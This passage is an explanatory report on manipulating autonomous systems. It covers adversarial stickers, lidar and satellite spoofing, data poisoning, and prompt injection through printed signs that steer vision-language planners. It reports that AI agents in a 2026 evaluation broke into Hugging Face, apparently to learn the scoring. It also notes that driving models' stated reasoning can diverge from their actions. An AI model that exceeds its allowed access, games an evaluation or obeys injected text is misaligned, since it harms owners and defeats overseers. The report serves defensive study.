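# Security threats from human-machine interaction and the manipulation of autonomous technologies for economic or political ends

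## What counts as manipulating an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses or reads its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones, automated trading programs and AI agents. An AI agent is built on a language model (an AI that produces text) and can use tools such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment.

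Manipulating an autonomous system means deliberately making it serve the manipulator's purpose against that of its owner, its users or the public. The purpose may be financial, such as stealing a parcel or trading at a false price, or political, such as grounding an opponent's drones. If the attacker controls what the system does for a time, the manipulation is hijacking. Often, though, the attacker only needs the system to make one wrong decision at the right moment.

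### Four ways into one robot

Most autonomous systems run the same loop. Sensors or data feeds supply information, software uses it to estimate the situation and weigh possible actions against a goal, and motors or software tools carry out the chosen action. That action changes the surroundings, which the system then senses again. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, placed the essence of autonomy in the middle of this loop, where the software decides "what to do next". There are far too many possible actions and outcomes to search, so the software settles for a good-enough answer based on limited information, computing power and time, and an attacker can exploit any of those limits.

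The loop also lets one false reading affect the system's later behavior. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, traces how this happens in AI agents. A hostile input alters the agent's reasoning, and the resulting decision writes something to memory or triggers a tool. The tool changes something outside the agent, which later reads that change as new input. With a plain chatbot, many failures go no further than the text on the screen unless a person acts on it.

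A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels from a shop to nearby flats. It steers by camera and satellite navigation, receives orders from the company's server over a mobile network, stops whenever a person stands in front of it, and opens its lid when a customer types a code.

A thief can **falsify the robot's input**. In signal spoofing, a counterfeit satellite signal shifts the robot's estimate of its position. A printed pattern on a wall might cause the vision software to classify a closed gate as an open path. This is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A similar attack on an AI agent is prompt injection, text that a language model follows as an instruction although the sender has no right to instruct it.

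The thief can instead **seize the control channel** by stealing an operator's password or breaking into the server, then send the robot a new destination. The robot's cameras and maps still work correctly, but it drives to the wrong address because the order came with valid credentials.

Someone can also **exploit the system's rules** as written, without sending a false signal or stealing a password. Because the robot halts for anyone in its path, two people, one in front and one behind, can hold it in an alley for as long as they like. If the company refunds every delivery that takes more than an hour, a customer can arrange the delay and collect the refund.

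Finally, the thief can **exploit the people around the robot**. A caller posing as a technician might talk a shop assistant into reading out the lid code. A resident might hold open the door of a locked building because the robot looks official. This is a small case of overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants.

Real plans combine these methods. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical administrator of security robots whose online profile shows that she likes model trains. A tailored advert leads her to a brochure containing malware, which copies her login, and whoever buys the login controls the robot. Better cameras on the robot would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker reaches the control channel through a person.

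Some attackers start much earlier, by planting material in the data a model learns from to change its later behaviour. This is called data poisoning. If the delivery robot learned good drop-off points from customer ratings, a few fake accounts could teach it to favour an unlit doorway. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a version that threatens large AI models. Developers often download training data from published lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their contents. As a partial remedy, the publisher of the list can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, and the developer can check every download against it.

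### Describing an attack

Whether the robot is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. One threat model for the robot might describe a thief who wants a single parcel, knows the route from watching it, and can access the street but not the server. The robot may withstand that thief but not a former engineer who kept a password.

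In the threat model Vassilev and colleagues describe, an attacker may want to put a system out of service, make it produce wrong results that suit the attacker, or extract private information. For the robot, that could mean a stalled fleet, a parcel at the wrong door or a stolen list of customers' addresses. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add the aim of getting round the owner's restrictions on its use. An attacker may have access to the training data, the source code or the model itself, or may only be able to submit queries. With AI agents, an attacker may also have access to web pages or documents that the agent will read.

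Attacks on a model are either white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's inner workings, or black-box, meaning the attacker does not. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks to learn how bad the worst case is. The distinction is not strict, because an attacker can sometimes build a rough working copy of a secret model by submitting many queries, then study the copy. Some attacks developed on openly published models also work against closed ones.

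An attack's effectiveness is usually measured by its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. A low rate can be misleading because attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts and a 95% chance in three hundred. Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a failed attack may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. A 1% rate is therefore reassuring where attempts are expensive or failures alert the defender, but much less so where anyone can send ten thousand emails for free.

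Published rates also depend on how hard the testers tried. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck would find, and that results from different papers often cannot be compared because they rest on different assumptions.

### Accident, misuse and harm without a manipulator

Low sun and a person with a lamp can both blind a robot's camera, but only the person who does it on purpose is manipulating the robot. Intent matters because an accident rate measures how often bad conditions occur by themselves, whereas an attacker seeks out the worst condition and produces it on demand. Millions of safe kilometres therefore show little about how a vehicle would fare against someone trying to crash it.

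An owner's ordinary misuse of a system is different from manipulation. In another scenario, Brundage and colleagues described an unknown buyer who pays cash for a cleaning robot, hides a bomb in it and sends it into a ministry, where it mixes with the ministry's own robots of the same brand and kills the finance minister. The robot did what its owner intended. The buyer exploited the building's defences, which let the robot in because it looked like the ministry's own.

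The distinction between misuse and manipulation is less clear when a manufacturer has built limits into a system. Although doing harm with a drone exactly as sold is misuse, an owner who removes the software that keeps the drone away from airports is manipulating it, because that software protects the public.

Harm can also occur without a manipulator. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Security agencies increasingly treat such cases alongside attacks. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) groups three sources of risk: hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective.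 This grouping makes sense because restricting what an agent may do limits the damage in all three cases. Deterrence and prosecution, however, are possible only when a person is responsible.

### What autonomy changes

Fraudsters deceived drivers, clerks and traders long before these machines existed, but one difference now is speed. A clerk who receives an odd instruction can ask a colleague about it, while an autonomous system may complete the transaction before anyone looks. Owners buy such systems largely so that they don't have to check each transaction. Where many systems respond to one another, one corrupted system can also set off a reaction across the group. Atkinson compared this with crowds and swarms, and noted that nobody can predict the result by studying the members one at a time.

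Bribing a guard compromises one person, but an attack on an autonomous system may work on every copy of it. Brundage and colleagues argued that if many robots run identical AI and meet the same stimulus, or if one central server directs them all, a single attack could make them fail together on an otherwise implausible scale. Their worst case was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons. An attacker who finds one flaw can use it against the whole fleet, but the owner can also repair the whole fleet with one update, so much depends on who finds the flaw first.

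The third change concerns authority, and computer security specialists have long called the problem the "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the customer did not, so it overwrote the billing information.

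The compiler, in Hardy's phrase, "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from the company, but its code could not specify which it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, since some customers had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and every new sensitive file would need a new check. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file has no token for it to give the compiler, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing to it.

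Like the compiler, an AI agent with access to its owner's inbox and bank card can be tricked into misusing that access, in this case by a stranger's email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the agent's problem is worse because programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He reasons that the model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it and has no built-in boundary between an owner's instruction and a stranger's data. This is a judgement about present designs and has not been proved, but nobody has proved those designs secure either. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal guarantees that modern cryptography often has.

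If the model cannot keep different parties' authority separate, the software around it must. David C recommends that a language model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the bank card than the stranger has. The rule is close to the remedy Hardy proposed nearly forty years earlier.

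### From spam filters to AI agents

Spam filters were among the first learning systems that people had a commercial reason to beat. A spammer could reword a message until it got through. If a filter kept learning from the mail it received, a spammer could also send messages that changed what it learned. Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and to 2008, against spam classifiers. In both cases, the attackers aimed to cause misclassification.

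Atkinson looked for other faults, peculiar to autonomous machines that pursue goals, that an attacker might induce. The ideas came from human mental disorders and from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An attacker could target the software that decides which events deserve attention, using a stream of distractions to draw scarce computing power away from the real task. An attacker could also exploit conflicts between goals. Planning software cannot be sure of detecting every such conflict in advance, so an attacker might create a situation in which the machine drops a safety policy to complete its mission, as HAL did. An adversary might even undermine a machine's stored beliefs through argument, which probably seemed fanciful in 2015 but resembles how people now attack AI agents.

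Atkinson's discussion was all conjecture, with no experiments and very little about who would manipulate these systems or why. Atkinson also dismissed attempts to restrict a machine's behaviour from outside as "ill-informed", because acting in unforeseen ways is the technology's main strength. David C recommends such restrictions. Atkinson was right that they sacrifice some of that strength, but for a system that reads strangers' messages and can spend its owner's money, the sacrifice looks well worth making.

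Brundage and 25 co-authors considered the attackers missing from earlier work, in a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They sorted threats into digital security (automated hacking, tailored fraud), physical security (weaponised drones, crashed vehicles) and political security (surveillance, propaganda, faked video). They covered AI as both a weapon and a target, but in the political domain they wrote almost entirely about its use as a weapon, for example to manipulate voters. They were much less concerned that voters or governments might manipulate AI. They didn't treat financial gain as a separate domain, and they looked only about five years ahead, to 2023, before AI agents came into wide use.

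NIST's taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is far more exact but also narrower. Vassilev and colleagues limit it to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave conventional hacking to other taxonomies and exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The three works differ considerably in which of the four ways of manipulating the delivery robot they cover.

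| Way in | Atkinson | Brundage and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead the input | Distraction, false beliefs | Adversarial examples, data poisoning | The main subject, in detail |
| Seize the control channel | Outside the subject | Stolen logins, hacked robots | Outside the scope |
| Exploit the rules | Conflicts between goals | Badly designed goals, in passing | Very little |
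| Work through people | Very little | Tailored deception of staff | Very little; public education as a defence |

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly criticizes NIST's taxonomy and its industry counterparts for each covering only part of the problem. This criticism is fair, although Cisco had reason to find fault with the other frameworks because it was introducing its own.

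Researchers have also tested some kinds of attack on AI agents more than others. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies of such attacks, all with public code or data, and 11 security benchmarks. Most of the evidence was about attacks on a single agent through its prompts, memory or tools. Threats that run between agents and humans were among the least tested. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the work they selected, not the whole field, and they did not set out to cover robots without language models.

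## How can objects and signs mislead a machine's perception?

An attacker can falsify what a camera or laser sensor picks up without a password or any contact with the machine. Researchers have worked on such attacks for more than a decade, first against image classifiers on laboratory computers and later against cars, drones and small robots.

### How an adversarial example works

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually between 0 and 255. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for every label it has, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Training uses another number, called the loss, which is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The training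 program adjusts the classifier's settings, called weights, to reduce the loss.

An attacker can turn this calculation round, leaving the weights alone and changing the picture so that the loss goes up. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a way of doing it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The original picture is x and the altered one is x′. L is the loss for the original picture and its correct label. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that value alone went up a little. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, giving +1 for an upward slope, −1 for a downward one and 0 for none. No pixel value changes by more than ε (epsilon), so when ε is small a person sees no difference.

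The effect can still be large because many small changes all raise the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 2 and the slopes average 0.00002 in size. Changing one pixel value then adds an average of only 0.00004 to the loss, but changing all 150,528 adds about 6. Under the most common loss, the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, a rise from near 0 to 6 takes that probability from almost 100% to about 0.25%. In a real classifier, the slopes change as the pixel values change, so attackers usually take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

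This is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, can compute the gradient on a surrogate, a similar model that anyone can download, and hope that the altered picture also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. The attacker can also estimate the gradient from the target model's answers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) compared a model's results for two versions of an image, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. They made twenty such comparisons at each step to get a rough estimate of the gradient's direction.

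An attack can also work with only partial access to the model. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs gradients only from the part of a driving model that extracts features from the camera image. The altered images look normal to a person. But the method changes the image after the camera has taken it, so the attacker must already have broken into the vehicle or its data link, and could probably do worse. An attacker without that access has to alter the scene itself.

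### From pixels to print

A printed pattern covers only part of what the camera sees, so the attacker no longer keeps the change within a small ε and instead alters a limited area as strongly as necessary. Passers-by can see the resulting patch but would probably take it for graffiti or art. The attacker is also limited by printers, which cannot reproduce every colour. As a car approaches, the patch looks larger to the camera, tilts and moves in and out of shadow, so a pattern tuned to one photograph will often fail in the next.

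The usual remedy is to optimise the patch's average effect over many views, a method known as expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates the patch at many distances, angles and light levels, computes the loss L for each, and adjusts the patch to raise the mean. Formally, the attacker looks for the patch δ that maximises E[L(t(x, δ))], where t places the patch in the scene x under randomly drawn viewing conditions and E is the average over those draws. The attacker is also limited by where the patch can go. Fernandez and colleagues used only existing advertising space, and their bus-shelter patch filled just 5–7% of the image's width when the car had to decide whether to brake.

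In the best-known physical attack, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used printed stickers to stop an object detector from registering a stop sign. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the method as white-box. It worked 63.5% of the time on the model the team designed it for and 18.9% on other models. News outlets had already reported in 2017 that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, though the team had not tested a commercial car.

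### The test on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial cars. They used the three published sign-hiding attacks that had shown some ability to transfer to other models in the physical world: the 2018 stickers and two successors from 2019 and 2022. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three. On the original target models, their copies did about as well as the originals or better (60.5% against 63.5%, 84.5% against 60.5%, and 98.7% against 98.8%), so bad copying is unlikely to explain the results on commercial cars.

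The team generated each attack on two freely available detectors, which gave six sticker designs for each type of sign. They tested the designs on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the US. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper does not link results to specific models. The team drove each car towards a sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, three times per combination, on an empty car-park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car did not show the driver the sign when the driver needed it.

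| Car | Sign | Keeps a detected sign in memory | Designs that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. The 2022 attack, whose inventors reported success against an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars.

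The two designs that worked did so on every run, and one of them was the 2018 sticker attack. So this car's stop-sign detector was more vulnerable to those stickers than most of the academic models tested with them. Wang and colleagues could not explain why because they had no access to the car's software.

The team tested each combination only three times, and an attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in sixteen. But 84 failures in 84 runs, spread over 28 combinations, leave little doubt that these attacks transfer badly. The claim that the results cover at least 33.2% of US cars with sign recognition is much weaker, because that figure counts every such car sold in 2023 by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

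### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars tested still behaved as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the spot.

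To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must hide it at every moment when the car might detect it, because one detection is enough. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the stickers work 90% of the time at each. The chance that they work at all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once. If the car detects it 10% of the time at each moment, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

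Both results depend on the moments being independent, but consecutive camera frames look alike, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If every moment had the same outcome, hiding a sign would succeed 90% of the time and faking one 10%. Real figures lie between these and the results for independent moments, so memory still makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake.

The faster a car approaches a sign, the fewer chances it has to detect it. Wang and colleagues calculate the number of chances by dividing the distance at which the car can first detect the sign by the distance it covers in the time needed to store a detection. If storing takes one second, a car approaching from 50 metres has about 22 chances at 5 mph, but fewer than four at 30 mph. With four chances, a sticker that defeats each one 90% of the time would keep the sign hidden on 66% of approaches. The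 tests were run at low speed for safety, which probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. C1 stored no detections and still resisted all six stop-sign designs, while the only car that missed a sign did store them. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates must account for a good part of the failures.

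Memory does change how to read older papers, many of which report the share of video frames in which the attack worked. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the 2018 attack in its white-box form for ordinary driving speeds, its success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches, largely because the stickers worked in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres from the sign. For the 2019 attack transferred to unfamiliar models, they calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding, so the low figure of 6.67% does not show that fake signs would rarely work.

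### Signs that a machine can read

Newer robots and experimental cars use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. A planner built on such a model can handle situations nobody programmed it for, partly because it can read. An attacker can exploit this ability by putting up a sign whose text the planner may treat as an instruction, which is a physical form of prompt injection.

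Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on three simulated tasks and a small robotic vehicle. One language model proposed short commands, the team pasted them into images of the scene, and the target model's answers guided the next proposals. A second program then searched for the combination of wording and colours that worked on the most images. The paper gives top success rates of 95.5% for making a drone follow the wrong car, 81.8% for making a driving model choose the attacker's action, and 72.8% for steering a drone in an emergency to an unsafe roof. (The 95.5% appears in the introduction. The results table has 92.0% and 92.5% for the two models tested.)

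For the robotic vehicle, the team printed the signs and photographed them with the vehicle's own camera in varying light, with a second vehicle blocking the way. OpenAI's GPT-4o output a command to go ahead in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4.3% when there was no sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so in 54% and 42% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. One GPT-4o answer contained a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to think that doing so was safe.

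The attacker in this threat model cannot touch the robot or see the model's weights, but can query the same model beforehand and knows the robot's task and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. That may be true of a hobby drone running an off-the-shelf model, but it is a stronger assumption for a company that builds its own driving software.

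Some of the rates also need to be compared with how often the model chooses the attacker's action without the sign. On driving images that the search had not used, InternVL chose that action 51% of the time with the sign and 33% without it, so much of the apparent attack success comes from the model's ordinary driving errors. GPT-4o's rate rose from 2% to 82% on the same task, so such errors explain little of its result.

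The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with good colours but badly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, and signs with both good colours and well-chosen words succeeded 73% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples the team tried, which could help an attacker hide a sign's meaning from people who read only English. A sign tuned to a single view did better in that view (84%) than the general-purpose sign, but worse in new scenes (48% compared with 71%).

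Both models are now old, but newer ones could be easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is the weaker of the two because it reads more accurately, and a model has to read a sign correctly to follow it. Designers can't make a robot ignore all text, because it ought to obey a road worker's handwritten "slow". The robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate where it appears, and a written sign carries no proof of who put it there.

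### Driving models that reason in language

Several companies and laboratories now build driving models that describe the scene and explain their plan before they act. Fernandez and colleagues attacked three open models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in a simulator, using printed-style patches without readable commands. The patches were meant to make a model recommend driving on towards a pedestrian at a crosswalk, or steer towards a barrier on a motorway. Patches made for one model kept 73–91% of their effect on the others. The patches also affected the model's output in 65–79% of frames during the critical seconds, long enough to defeat a safeguard that only waits for a brief error to pass.

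This transfer rate is far higher than the one Wang and colleagues found on commercial cars, and the setting probably explains much of the difference. The three models are research systems with a single simulated camera, and two of them use closely related image encoders, the components that turn pictures into features. If manufacturers build on the same few encoders, their cars may share weaknesses too.

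Training a model specifically for driving may or may not help. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) digitally altered driving videos and reported attack success rates of 71–96.5% on two general-purpose models but only 46–47% on Dolphins, a driving model. Fernandez and colleagues, however, had found Dolphins the most vulnerable of the three models they tested. These results do not strictly conflict, because the studies compared Dolphins with different models and used different measures. Bin Jahlan and colleagues measured success by how few words the model's descriptions of the original and altered videos had in common, so a harmless paraphrase could count as a success. They also did not test whether the changed descriptions would affect how a vehicle drives.

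Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which are closer to industrial practice. They garbled the text instructions with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, like the errors faulty speech recognition might produce, but left the camera images unchanged. In a simulator where each decision affected the next, this pushed the route off course in up to 72% of runs and changed the stated reasoning in up to 62%. A higher figure in the paper, 89%, comes from recorded scenes in which the attacker could try many corruptions and keep the most effective one.

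The simulator runs garbled the text at random, without a deliberate search for harmful changes, so they show unreliability at least as much as vulnerability to an attacker. An attacker would also need access to the text channel, and simple rule-based filtering of the text removed much of the problem. More troublingly, changes in the car's reasoning were only weakly related to changes in its route. The car sometimes drove as before despite a changed explanation, and it sometimes went badly off course when the explanation had hardly changed. An operator who monitors such a car by reading its stated reasons could miss a successful attack.

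### False laser returns

Most robotaxis also carry lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections. The distance to an object is the speed of light multiplied by the delay, divided by two, so a reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) indicates an object 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement many thousands of times a second and combines the results into a cloud of points. An attacker who sends a fake pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds creates a point at 15 metres. This technique, called signal spoofing, can add objects to the cloud or remove them.

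Making driving software detect a fake object was difficult at first. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that when false pulses were replayed at a sensor, the driving software Baidu Apollo registered no obstacle, because a real car produces a much wider cluster with many more points. Attackers have since learned to inject thousands of points per frame. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates such attacks, assumes an attacker at the roadside who knows the sensor's published scan pattern but nothing about the software that processes its data.

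An attacker can also remove an object from a LiDAR sensor's view more crudely, by firing pulses much faster than the sensor does so that false returns swamp nearly every genuine one. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), the resulting point cloud is close to random noise and has too little structure to recover the original scene.

To hinder attacks, manufacturers have made some sensors vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that must be synchronised with the scan. Some sensors also send pulses in pairs with a particular gap and reject returns that lack it. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (2024) reported that neither feature was enough in a study of nine commercial sensors, which found weaknesses in both older and newer generations.

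These early demonstrations all involved stationary or very slow targets at short range. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds a moving lidar by its infrared light, tracks it and aims at it from 110 metres away. On a private road, the device hid a pedestrian from a car approaching at 60 km/h in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed. The device also projected a false wall of about 1,000 points in front of a moving car, though this worked only on an older sensor with a predictable scan.

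Sensors that check the gap between pulses resisted the attack somewhat better. At 60 km/h, a refined version of the attack hid the pedestrian from one of these sensors every time at distances down to 40 metres, but its success rate dropped to 50% between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure may still overstate the attack's effect, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at this range even without an attack.

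In Sato and colleagues' 60 km/h runs, the software only processed the sensor data and did not control the car. A licensed driver was at the wheel for safety. The researchers tested a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program, only at low speed. At 5 km/h it ran into an inflatable car that it had stopped for in the run without an attack, and at 15 km/h it stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

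False returns can also make a robot misjudge its position, since many robots locate themselves by matching each scan to previous ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) did this even on city streets and indoors, where many genuine landmarks had protected robots from earlier attacks. They could also detect the attack by comparing the estimated position with readings from the robot's motion sensors, which a laser cannot alter.

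An attacker can mislead a lidar sensor with mirrors instead of a laser. The experiments in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deflect the sensor's own pulses, which made real objects disappear or phantom ones appear. In tests with Autoware and a simulator, these reflections led to hazardous driving. A mirror is cheap and emits nothing that a detector could pick up, but it has to be in exactly the right place.

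### How far the results carry over to real fleets

Laboratory success rates are a poor guide to the risk for any particular fleet. In the one broad test on commercial cars, the success rate was about an eighth of the published figure, and black-box attacks have still had little testing outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues' table of attacks on machine vision includes six that are both physical and black-box. Three of these were tested in simulators, two on existing image collections, and only one on real-world data.

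A vehicle that combines several sensors should be harder to mislead than one with a single sensor, but this depends on how its software handles disagreements between them. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, finds that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the combined picture. If the software gives enough weight to a camera that still shows a pedestrian, the car can brake. Sign recognition may rely on the camera alone. Wang and colleagues found evidence of other inputs for only one of the 13 leading brands that offer it in the US.

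Attacks that make a vehicle perceive something that isn't there probably carry over best to real roads, because they need to work only briefly and a robber or saboteur could exploit the needless stop they cause. But anyone can stop a robotaxi for free by stepping in front of it, so lasers and printed patches make sense mainly for someone who wants to act at a distance, avoid notice or affect many vehicles in turn. Readable signs cost less, since they need only paper and some practice on the right model, and they will become more dangerous if fleets hand more decisions to vision-language models.

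None of these studies documents an attack of this kind on a public road by anyone other than researchers. Their evidence comes from simulators, a car-park roof, private test roads and a small robot, and they were not designed to investigate crimes. The absence of such cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because infrared laser light is invisible and an attacker can wipe a message from a display in a second. Unless the vehicle had kept its raw sensor data, an investigator might find only that the car braked, or failed to brake, for no apparent reason.

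## How are vehicles, drones and robots taken over or led off course?

An attacker who controls a machine's satellite-navigation receiver or the radio link that carries its operator's commands can decide where the machine goes, even though neither has a learned model to mislead. Unlike the attacks with stickers and lasers, interference with satellite navigation is common outside the laboratory and affects thousands of ships and aircraft.

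### How a receiver calculates its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time it sends the signal. The receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the result by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A signal from a GPS satellite directly overhead travels about 20,200 kilometres in 67 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so if a signal seems to arrive one microsecond late, the calculated distance is about 300 metres too long.

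The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap one, and its error would spoil every distance. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as one more unknown, alongside its three coordinates:

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c · b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ is that satellite's position, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Solving for b and the three coordinates of x takes four equations, one per satellite, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

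If an attacker delays every signal by the same microsecond, the whole delay ends up in b, so the receiver gets the time wrong but the position right. To shift the position, the attacker has to change the delays by different amounts. For example, to make a receiver place itself 300 metres too far east, the attacker must make the signal from a satellite low in the east seem to arrive a microsecond early, one from low in the west a microsecond late, and one from overhead on time.

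Signal spoofing uses counterfeit signals to lead vehicles, drones and robots off course. Civil GPS signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and they carry no signature. Jamming drowns out the genuine signals with noise. Crews usually notice jamming at once because the position disappears, whereas spoofing can produce a false position without any warning in the cockpit, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Jamming may still be enough for an attacker. Many drones that lose their position switch to a more cautious fallback mode, such as hovering or landing, and a thief may only need a parcel drone to land early.

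### The yacht experiment

In June 2013 Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the navigation of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. Their transmitter was about the size of a briefcase. It first sent faint counterfeit signals that matched the genuine ones, then gradually raised their power until the yacht's receivers followed the counterfeits. It then began to shift the false position.

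The display on the bridge showed the yacht drifting off its planned track. When the crew corrected the course, they steered the yacht off that track, while the display showed it back on. No alarm sounded. The team's transmitter was on board, close to the yacht's antennas, which is an advantage few attackers would have. But the experiment showed that an attacker could steer a ship without touching its controls, as long as each false shift in its displayed position was small.

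### The scale of interference in 2025 and 2026

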